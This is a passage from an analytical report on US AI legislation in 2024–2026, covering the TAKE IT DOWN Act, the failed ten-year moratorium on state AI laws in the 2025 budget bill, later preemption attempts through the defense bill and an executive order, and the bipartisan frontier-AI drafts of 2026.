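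In 2026 CAISI was still a unit of NIST that depended on yearly appropriations and voluntary agreements with companies. Several bills introduced that year would establish it in law. Lutnick renamed the center as commerce secretary, and until one of those bills passes, a secretary can close it about as easily.

### The spending bill that collapsed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act got further than the institute bill that December. Cruz had introduced it in June with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on December 3. Two weeks later, congressional leaders released a 1,547-page continuing resolution to fund the government until March 14. The resolution included the act as Title IX, according to AGORA's *Take It Down Act*.

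Techdirt's *Take It Down Act Has Best Of Intentions, Worst Of Mechanisms* describes the Take It Down Act as "quietly inserted" at the last minute, after the writer had heard that it would be left out. Cruz's staff did announce it publicly, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Multiple Cruz-Led, Bipartisan Bills Included in End-of-Congress Legislation*, which said that three of his bills were in the resolution and on track to become law that week. But few people could have studied the details in time. Axios, for example, reported that the act covered deepfake pornography of children, although it also covers adults and real photographs.

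Cruz's influence explains much of the difference between the two measures. He helped keep the institute bill out of one package and had written the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which went into the next. With a different senior Republican on the committee, the results might have been reversed, so the two cases provide little evidence about which kinds of AI policy are easier to pass in packages.

The resolution lasted about a day. On December 18 Elon Musk, then a close ally of the president-elect, called it one of the worst bills ever written and posted dozens of messages against it. Trump and Vice President-elect JD Vance demanded a "streamlined" bill that also raised the debt ceiling, and Johnson withdrew the text (Axios). On December 19 a shorter version failed in the House, 174 to 235 (FastDemocracy's *American Relief Act, 2025*). A third version, without the debt ceiling increase, passed the House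 the next day, 366 to 34, and the Senate cleared it early on December 21.

That final bill was just over 100 pages long. *The spending bill that averted a shutdown shrank* (Ma, 2024) lists what negotiators cut, including the deepfake provision, new rules for the companies that manage drug benefits, and a pay rise for members of Congress. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was dropped because of the bill it was in. Musk and Trump had complained about the package as a whole, and Musk's platform, X, had joined the lobbying over the act, according to The Independent.

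### What became of the dropped measures

Congress later took up several items that had been dropped from the December resolution. The night the resolution passed, the Senate also passed a separate bill giving the city of Washington control over the RFK stadium site. A year later, Congress included limits on American investment in Chinese technology in the FY2026 defense act.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act had to be reintroduced in January 2025 because bills expire at the end of each Congress. It was in a much stronger position than most bills, since Cruz now chaired the committee responsible for it and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it on April 28 by 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on May 19. In February 2026 it was the only enacted law listed in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm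 Steptoe's selective survey of dozens of AI bills.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's success depended on House leaders who were willing to give it floor time, as well as on unanimous support in the Senate. The same tracker includes the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. The Senate passed that bill by unanimous consent in 2024 and again in January 2026, but by February the House had not voted on it.

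Losing its place in the package delayed the act by five months. But opponents had defeated the institute bill before the year's last package was written. Weak support among Senate Republicans kept it out of that package, so its omission was probably not a separate cause of its failure.

### How closely Congress examined the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Senate Commerce Committee gave the TAKE IT DOWN Act less attention than the procedure allows, although a standalone bill is supposed to get more than a rider does. On July 31, 2024, the committee approved the act in a single voice vote with 23 other bills, on subjects including sea turtles and illegal red snapper fishing (Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024)). At the same meeting, the AI Safety Institute bill had its own vote and a contested series of amendments, but it never became law, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act did.

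The Senate passed the act in a few minutes in December 2024, after replacing its text with a new version from Cruz and Klobuchar. Senator Ron Wyden feared that the act could push providers of encrypted messaging to weaken their encryption, and that people could abuse it to remove lawful speech, according to the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2024). He called these "solvable issues" and regretted that the sponsors had not solved them. A single objection would have stopped the bill, though few senators would want to block one like it. Wyden did not object because he shared its aim of helping victims.

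The House Energy and Commerce Committee spent hours on the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025, but approved most of the other technology bills that day with little discussion (Broadband Breakfast's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House Commerce, But Not Without a Fight*). Democrats offered several amendments, including one from Debbie Dingell to protect constitutional speech and others to attach the Kids Online Safety Act and to restore two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom Trump had fired. The committee adopted none of them and approved the bill 49 to 1.

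Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Commerce Committee, accused Republicans of "categorically refusing" to amend the Take It Down Act. The chair, Brett Guthrie, said that keeping the text the Senate had already passed would let the House vote soon after the Easter break (Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act 49-1* (2025)). Any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate. The full House then used its fast procedure for uncontroversial bills, which allows no amendments. Two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, cast the only votes against the bill.

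House members therefore could only accept or reject the bill's text, as with a package. The standalone route did give them a separate recorded vote, and it gave critics a public committee debate that the House would have skipped if the December resolution had passed. But it did not change the text, and the encryption problem that Wyden raised in December remained in April, when civil society groups and security experts were still asking for an exemption.

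### The removal duty and its critics

The act has two main parts. The first makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. This part took effect when Trump signed the law.

The second part applies to websites and apps that host their users' content. When someone validly reports such an image of themselves, the platform must remove it within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, the FTC has been able to treat a failure to comply like a violation of its own consumer protection rules and seek fines.

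Critics mostly accept the first part and object to the second, the 48-hour rule. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, considers the rule likely unconstitutional because it encourages automated filtering that also removes lawful speech (Axios' *Former Biden official works to squash deepfakes bill worries* (2025)). Platforms risk a fine for leaving up an unlawful image but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith, so their safest policy is to remove whatever people report. The act also gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal and sets no specific penalty for false reports. Trump added to the worry in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

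The sponsors replied that the act is narrow. An AI-made image counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, and the crime does not cover images that are a matter of public concern. They also argued that victims need the images taken down quickly. Cruz often cited Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude images of her. The images stayed on Snapchat for months until Cruz's office intervened.

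This defends the criminal part and a short deadline well, but it is weaker on the removal duty, which lacks the exception for matters of public concern. The comparable removal system in US copyright law, in place since 1998, lets users contest removals and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Congress could have copied both safeguards without lengthening the deadline for genuine victims, which supports Wyden's view that the problems were solvable.

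The courts may have to decide the constitutional question if the FTC brings a case against a platform that contests it. The act contains no clause overriding state laws on the same subject, and it has no end date. The FTC can choose which platforms to pursue, but it cannot lengthen the 48 hours or add a right of appeal, because only Congress can change the statute.

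## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws in the budget reconciliation bill

Five months after the December 2024 package collapsed, House Republicans added a ban on enforcing most state and local AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained most of President Trump's tax and spending program. The ban was much more ambitious than the AI measures in the December package, and the bill was much larger. It went through Congress by budget reconciliation, so it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The ban stayed in the bill for seven weeks.

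### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the bill late on a Sunday in May 2025 and took it up that Tuesday afternoon, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). The 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation was in section 43201, which gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, told members that the moratorium was meant to "protect the integrity of this project", IAPP reported.

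*One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (AGORA, 2025) would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce. It used the 2021 definition of AI and also covered "automated decision systems", meaning any computation based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. An ordinary credit score would probably qualify. The ban would have applied to existing laws as well as new ones.

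States could still have enforced laws whose main purpose was to help companies deploy AI or to speed up permits for it. Shortly before the House vote, the drafters added an exemption for laws with criminal penalties. Supporters also said that generally applicable laws, such as consumer protection rules, would not be affected. The law professor Gabriel Weil disputed this, and the wording supports him. The exception for general laws was one of three conditions joined by "and", so a law had to meet all three, including that its main purpose was to promote AI. By late June, Senate drafters had changed that "and" to "or".

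The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214, so one switched vote would have defeated it. On June 3, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said she had not noticed the clause. She called it "a pause for 10 years in federalism" and threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the clause still in it, MeriTalk reported.

The clause was on page 277 of 1,038, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). Democrats had attacked it in committee and national news outlets had covered it before the vote, so it was hardly secret. Greene's admission is better evidence of how little attention members pay to one clause in a bill they already intend to support.

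### How the Byrd rule rewrote the ban

Under the Byrd rule, a provision's budgetary effect is not enough if it is "merely incidental" to some other policy. A provision with no budgetary effect can still survive if it is a necessary condition of one that has such an effect. Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that the House ban failed every test, since the Commerce Department could buy new software without suspending the AI laws of fifty states.

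Weil cited two precedents from 2021, when the parliamentarian told Democrats, who then controlled the Senate, that a higher minimum wage and legal status for some undocumented immigrants did not belong in reconciliation bills. Both policies would have affected the budget far more directly than a ban on state AI laws. Republicans had the votes to disregard the parliamentarian, but Majority Leader John Thune had already said that doing so would be "totally akin to killing the filibuster".

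Senate Commerce chair Ted Cruz instead made the ban a condition on federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which gives states $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet to places that lack it. Under the text he released on June 5, a state that enforced AI laws would have received no further BEAD money. The text dropped the House's exemption for criminal penalties. It also added $500 million to the program and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, according to the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025).

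One subsection of this first Senate version withheld the money, but another still flatly prohibited eligible states from enforcing AI laws. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, thought this version would probably have failed the Byrd rule, as the House text would have.

The next draft covered only states that received BEAD money after the bill became law. It also set aside $25 million to negotiate bulk contracts for AI infrastructure, which helped the provision pass the parliamentarian's review, according to Axios (2025). Congress's budget office could now estimate a small cost for individual parts of the section. Cruz's drafters replaced "moratorium" with "temporary pause", although the pause still lasted ten years. The parliamentarian cleared this draft on the weekend of June 21.

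### $500 million or $42.45 billion

Cruz described the result as a voluntary program, saying that a state could ignore the pause if it did not want a share of the new $500 million. His office said the budget office had confirmed this reading (Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025)). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. The Commerce Department had already committed that money to the states, but they could not spend most of it until the federal government approved their final plans.

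Cantwell's memo to colleagues, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, used Utah as an example. The department had committed $317 million to Utah, which had already passed a law requiring some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. The new condition applied to money under "this section", which Cantwell read as the whole BEAD statute. On that reading, Utah would have had to certify that it was not enforcing its AI law before it could pass any of the $317 million to the companies building its networks, even if it had not asked for any of the new money. The new money equaled about 1.2 percent of the original BEAD funding.

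Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, took a position between the senators' in *The AI Moratorium*. They agreed with Cruz that the main condition applied only to new commitments. But the bill also changed the rules for taking money back across the entire program. A state that accepted any of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could have lost its whole grant. If the department had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have put $317 million at risk to gain less than $4 million.

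Bullock and Arnold also warned that if a state declined and the department took back its old money for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state would have had to accept the pause to recover it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department ran the program, added to the suspicion by posting that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which a voluntary program could do only if nearly every state joined.

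The parliamentarian reopened the review and found that the provision complied "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million," Senate Democrats announced on June 27 (Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025)). Cruz published a revised text the same day. The Center for American Progress, which had led the criticism, conceded that the revision fixed nearly every problem the group had raised. But a state that took new money and then broke the pause could still have lost its existing grant, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) explained three days later.

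| Text | States covered | Length | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | All | 10 years | None |
| Senate, June 5 | All that were eligible for BEAD | 10 years | Future BEAD payments, with power to take back existing grants |
| Senate, June 25 | Those receiving BEAD money after enactment | 10 years | Disputed: $500 million or all $42.45 billion |
| Senate, June 27 | Those taking part of the new $500 million | 10 years | The new money, plus the existing grants of states that took it and broke the pause |
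| Blackburn and Cruz, June 29 | Same as June 27 | 5 years | Same as June 27 |

The moratorium may still have had another Byrd rule problem. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, pointed out that the pause was still worded as a direct prohibition on states. Courts had let private parties sue under similar wording in the 1978 law that deregulated airlines, so an AI company could probably have sued to block a state law. Such a right to sue, held by companies outside the grant agreement, can hardly be a necessary condition of the grant.

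The June 27 ruling greatly reduced what the measure could achieve even if it passed. The large states whose rules most worried supporters, such as California, could now turn down a modest sum and keep their laws.

### The arguments over a pause

Supporters first pointed to the more than 1,000 AI bills moving through state legislatures (Tene, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025)). That figure exaggerates the burden, because most bills never become law. But a developer usually sells the same model in every state and must follow each law that does pass, so one large state's strict rules can in effect apply nationwide. Cruz made this point in a one-page summary of his June 25 text (MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025)).

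The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collected statements from trade groups. Several argued that a patchwork of state laws hurts small firms most because they cannot afford the compliance work, and others warned that it would slow American companies in their race with China. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute defended the moratorium as a way to get regulation right rather than fast.

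Supporters could also point to Congress's constitutional power over commerce between states, and to earlier laws that limited state regulation without putting much federal regulation in its place. One barred states from regulating airline fares and routes, and a later one barred them from taxing internet access. Weil considers both far too narrow to serve as precedents. The moratorium would have displaced state rules on privacy, elections, infrastructure and children's mental health, with no substantial federal policy to replace them.

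Most opponents pointed to the lack of a national standard. California state senator Scott Wiener, whose AI safety bill the governor had vetoed in 2024, complained that Congress could not regulate AI itself but could stop others from doing so (Fortune (2025)). Supporters answered that a pause would give Congress time to write one. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether Congress would have used the time to do so.

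There was reason to doubt that Congress would pass a federal AI law, since it had not passed a general privacy law either. A long ban also weakens the incentive to pass one. Companies that prefer no rules would only have had to block a federal bill for ten years, and blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. A two-year pause would have put some pressure on them, because state laws would soon have taken effect again.

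Ten years was also a long time for the people whom state laws protect. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, told PolitiFact that for children it amounts to "a whole generation". Cantwell's staff listed dozens of laws that they thought the pause would stop, including a 1981 Arkansas rule on automated telemarketing calls (Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). Some of their examples depend on the broadest possible reading of the definitions, but judges might well have read them that way.

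Many Republicans objected on behalf of their states. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, told Republican senators that Congress should not restrict the states on a subject it did not yet understand. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law, and the state's senior senator, John Cornyn, worried about what would happen to it (The Texas Tribune).

The committee's Democrats also complained about procedure. In a June 11 letter, they asked Cruz to let the committee debate and amend his text, on which it had held no hearing (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Commerce Committee Democrats Call for Regular Order*). The House committee had at least debated its version, and Congress had discussed the federal role in AI at several general hearings (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). None of those discussions covered the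 BEAD condition, which Cruz introduced on June 5. The text changed three more times by June 29, so no committee of either chamber examined the version that reached the Senate floor.

### The compromise that lasted a day

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the provision, removing it would take only four Republican votes. The Texas Tribune named four Republicans who strongly opposed the provision: Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Cruz therefore had to win back at least one of them.

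Blackburn was the obvious choice because she did not object to preemption in principle. Axios (2025) reported that she had privately proposed a two-year pause that would have exempted every existing state law. She particularly wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which gives artists and others rights against AI imitations of them.

On Sunday, June 29, the two senators agreed on a five-year pause. The text, published as the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, let states keep enforcing general laws. Its examples included the laws Blackburn cared about, which covered child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. To qualify, a law had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

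*The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), published that night, argued that the condition probably undid the exemptions. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued instead that the compromise left the exemption for general laws intact and merely added examples. Arnold and Bullock have the better argument on the laws Blackburn wanted to save, because a law written specifically for AI is hard to classify as a general one. Even under R Street's reading, companies could have spent years testing the phrase in court.

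Blackburn withdrew on Monday night. She said the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection, and that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy (Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025)). She then joined Cantwell, Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

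### The 99 to 1 vote

The Senate adopted that amendment early on July 1, during 27 hours of almost continuous voting. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, and Cruz voted to delete his own provision. The amendment also removed the $500 million, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025).

The margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz knew he had lost and suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which records no names, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote (Axios (2025)). Senators who favored the moratorium could no longer save it, and voting to keep it would only have meant explaining that vote at home, where 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed it. The decisive opposition probably came from Democrats and a handful of Republicans.

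Cruz told the Senate that his deal with Blackburn "would have passed easily". That is hard to test, but there is some reason to doubt it. Even without Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins could have removed the provision by voting with all the Democrats, unless the new exemptions had persuaded one of them to keep it.

Several senators who voted to remove the provision wanted federal rules that would override state ones, or were at least open to a national framework. Blackburn called for such rules, and Cantwell said the vote would let senators work together on a federal framework. The vote is therefore good evidence that senators would not publicly defend a long pause with nothing in its place. It gives little indication of how they would vote on preemption combined with a federal standard, which Republican leaders were still pursuing after the budget bill passed.

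### What reconciliation did to the measure

Reconciliation gave the moratorium a realistic chance. Weil judged that it almost certainly lacked the support to pass as ordinary legislation, which faces a 60-vote hurdle in the Senate. In a reconciliation bill, it could survive unless a majority opposed it. The bill as a whole passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4.

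The reconciliation procedure also made the measure less effective for its supporters, who wanted uniform rules across the country. To satisfy the Byrd rule, drafters created a spending program mainly to have something to attach the ban to. The June 27 text could not have guaranteed uniform rules because states could decline the pause, which was backed by a penalty that few people understood.

Tying the pause to broadband also gave some Republicans another reason to oppose it, because the grants were popular. This probably mattered less than the federalism objection, since Greene had spoken out against the pause two days before Cruz first proposed the BEAD condition. But the broadband link let Cantwell argue about rural internet instead of AI, a much easier case to make to Republican senators.

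The moratorium finally failed because the open round of amendments at the end of Senate debate let a simple majority remove a single provision. House members had no separate vote on it when they passed the bill in May. If negotiators had put the same clause into a finished defense bill, its opponents would have had to defeat the whole bill or persuade the negotiators to drop the clause.

After the vote, Guthrie promised to keep seeking preemption (Inside Privacy). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that supporters could try again through another reconciliation bill or a bipartisan deal that included federal rules, but it considered the deal particularly unlikely in the political climate of the time. A second reconciliation bill would again have faced the Byrd rule and amendment votes.

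## Preemption of state AI laws after the budget bill

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, Republican leaders tried to attach it to the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. When that failed, President Trump tried an executive order. During 2026, supporters of preemption in Congress began writing bills that offered federal rules for AI developers in exchange for overriding state ones.

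### The attempt in the defense bill

On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the House was "looking at" adding preemption to the NDAA. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* that negotiators hoped to settle the bill before Thanksgiving, ten days later. Each chamber had already passed its own version without preemption. In *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a statement for the advocacy group ARI, MacKenzie complained that nobody had published a text or said how long the ban would last. Critics could only guess which state laws were at risk.

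A coalition of technology companies pressed for the provision, with support from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Trump publicly backed a ban. According to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the plan "a poison pill" and promised to block it. On November 26, about 80 House Democrats wrote to the leaders of both parties, in a letter that Rep. Matsui's office (2025) released. They objected that Congress had put nothing in place of the state laws, and that using a must-pass bill would bypass the committees. One signer, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, co-wrote a preemption bill six months later. Republicans were divided, with state legislators, attorneys general and some of Trump's best-known supporters against the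 plan.

On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that leaders were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). His remark suggests that the choice of bill was the problem, but the same act limited American investment in Chinese technology, so negotiators did not require every provision to be about defense. The more likely obstacle was that the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans held only 53 seats, so the text had to be acceptable to some Democrats.

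The defense bill gave opponents a veto they had lacked in the budget bill, where they needed a majority. They also didn't have to defeat the provision in public. It never came to a vote in December, so no roll call shows how many Republicans would have supported it. Similar proposals failed in two very different bills within five months, which suggests that the main problem was preempting state laws without a federal substitute. That evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because nobody outside the negotiations could compare the second text with the first.

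### What an executive order can do to state law

Nine days after Scalise's remark, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" ineligible for federal broadband (BEAD) money not spent on building networks. Senator Ted Cruz had tried to write a similar condition into the budget bill.

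An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and states do not have to obey it. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state laws, but a president's policy preferences do not. The Justice Department can sue a state, and a judge then decides whether the state's law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Agencies can attach conditions to grants or override state rules by regulation only as far as Congress has authorized them to. To displace a whole category of state laws for the sake of uniformity, Congress has to pass a statute.

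The administration argues that some state AI laws are already unlawful, in which case it needs only a favorable court judgment. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts sometimes find implied preemption where Congress never mentioned state law. But a policy statement only gives an agency's reading of the law, and judges may disagree. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law at all.

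By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration has had more effect by pressuring states. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI Act, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement before any judge had ruled. Colorado had already postponed the act in August 2025, before the order, but the lawsuits probably hastened its retreat.

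In Utah, a frontier AI bill sponsored by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator. Illinois legislators, by contrast, passed a new frontier safety law in the spring of 2026. The order has therefore made some states more cautious without taking away any state's power to legislate.

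### The March framework and the June draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard", "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", and rely on existing agencies and industry standards. EPIC said the plan provided little protection. The plan also offered Democrats little reason to give up the state laws.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026). Trahan eventually agreed. She wrote that her reason was Mythos, the Anthropic model announced in April whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. But the bill carrying preemption, its content, and the apparent danger of AI had all changed since her November letter, so her change of position can't be attributed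 to any one of them.

On June 4 the two released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, which is a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined them. The draft was effectively an omnibus, with 45 sections covering frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists twelve existing bipartisan bills that the draft incorporated. One was the latest version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, the CAISI bill that was left out of the December 2024 packages. Another would extend a law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks.

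The core of the draft was a trade. On one side, section 111 would have required large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to report serious safety incidents and publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Section 112 would have required large developers to hire government-licensed outside auditors to examine them twice a year. Penalties would have run up to $1 million a day.

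Section 121 of the bipartisan AI draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have enforced laws on how people use or deploy AI, as well as laws of general application. According to a document from Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI content.

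### How far "development" reaches

Some commentators thought the draft would override only the three frontier safety laws and future ones like them, but Bullock thinks a court would read it more broadly. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, fine-tuning the model and judging whether it is safe to release. The wording "specifically regulating" was new to preemption law, so judges would have had to reason from similar statutes.

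In those cases courts have usually looked at what a state law does, not only at what it claims to regulate. Bullock's example is a Supreme Court case about slaughterhouses, which federal law shields from state regulation. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs treated inhumanely. The Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, and that if such bans were allowed, any state could evade the federal law by regulating sales instead. By the same reasoning, a state rule on chatbots would be at risk of preemption if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

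That could endanger child safety laws that nominally cover the operators of chatbots. Bullock is uncertain about these laws, but thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of a Texas law on deliberately harmful AI systems. His prediction is persuasive, though the draft's exemption for "post-deployment activities" might have protected more state laws than he fears. Companies and states would have spent much of the three years litigating which laws the draft overrode.

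### Was it a fair trade?

Defenders of the bargain could say that federal rules would do more than the state laws they replaced. Bullock, though a critic of the preemption clause, makes this case well. California's law lets a company comply with a vague document, such as xAI's. Illinois will require audits, but the companies pay the auditors, who will compete to be lenient unless someone sets standards for them. Illinois is poorly placed to set those standards for firms in California. The Commerce Department could write rules on conflicts of interest and the minimum quality of safety documents, and revoke an auditor's license. Bullock also wants federal officials to gain experience before they need it in an emergency.

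The opponents' best argument was about laws that states had not yet written. Brad Carson, president of ARI, said the draft turned the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft had no child safety provisions but might have displaced state ones. The House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition within hours.

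Bullock's position is between the camps. He calls the federal part the best framework anyone had proposed, but the bill as a whole harmful, because it would have blocked state laws from 2027 through 2029, just as the risks became harder to deny. He would accept Congress displacing state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports if it replaced them with federal rules on the same subjects. This is a sensible test, and the 2025 proposals do not meet it.

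### The shared expiry date

Sections 111 and 112 would have expired after three years, at the same time as the preemption. A shared sunset clause changes what each side can gain by waiting. The 2025 moratorium would have rewarded companies for blocking federal rules. If Congress had enacted the June draft at the end of 2026, the two sections and the preemption would all have lapsed at the end of 2029 unless Congress renewed them. Preemption suspends a state law without repealing it, so the old state laws would have become enforceable again. Developers who wanted one national rule would then have had to ask Congress for it, and supporters of stricter rules could have demanded concessions in return.

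How much the end of preemption would affect large developers depends on which state laws are ready to take effect. After three years of preemption, the laws coming back into force would be those of 2025 and 2026, which large developers already know how to follow. During those three years, states might pass tougher laws that would take effect only when preemption ended. That would restore some of the pressure, if the courts allowed it.

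The federal requirements would also have been in full effect for less than three years. A later version of the bill gives officials 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors, and gives the largest developers up to a year after the first license is issued to hire an auditor. On that schedule, the first mandatory assessment could come eighteen months or more after enactment, at least halfway through the law's three-year term. The preemption would have applied from the start unless the drafters delayed it.

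A sunset clause is also supposed to make Congress update the rules. Three years is a long time in AI, but a three-year limit is better than an open-ended statute that nobody has the votes to amend. The obvious precedent, the ban on state taxes on internet access, is not encouraging. Congress passed it for three years in the rushed 1998 omnibus, extended it repeatedly, and made it permanent in a 2016 trade bill. Companies got used to the protection, and each renewal was easier than a fresh debate. However, the ban carried no federal duties, so the companies it protected gave up nothing when it was renewed.

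The AI deal's expiry date carried another danger. An unrelated dispute could have delayed its renewal, and both the duties and the protection would then have lapsed without anyone deciding that they should. Disagreements about a federal cybersecurity agency had already helped to delay a long renewal of the information-sharing law that the June draft would have extended. That law dates from 2015 and was due to lapse at the end of September 2026.

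### What went into the FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same six sponsors introduced a much smaller bill, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presented the bill as a product of the wider draft. The bill kept the duties on frontier developers and the preemption, but left out the titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The sponsors did not say why they split the draft. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, said Congress needed "a bill like this that can actually pass this Congress". A narrow bill has fewer committees to satisfy, and House leaders referred this one to only two.

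The split shows that the sponsors could set aside education grants and cybersecurity but regarded the duties and the preemption as inseparable. Neither party's sponsors would have had much reason to support either one alone, so the bill was still a package even though it covered a single subject.

The sponsors also rewrote the trade. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer:

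- Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a risk framework and have a yearly outside audit.
- Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed organization to keep judging whether their safeguards are adequate.

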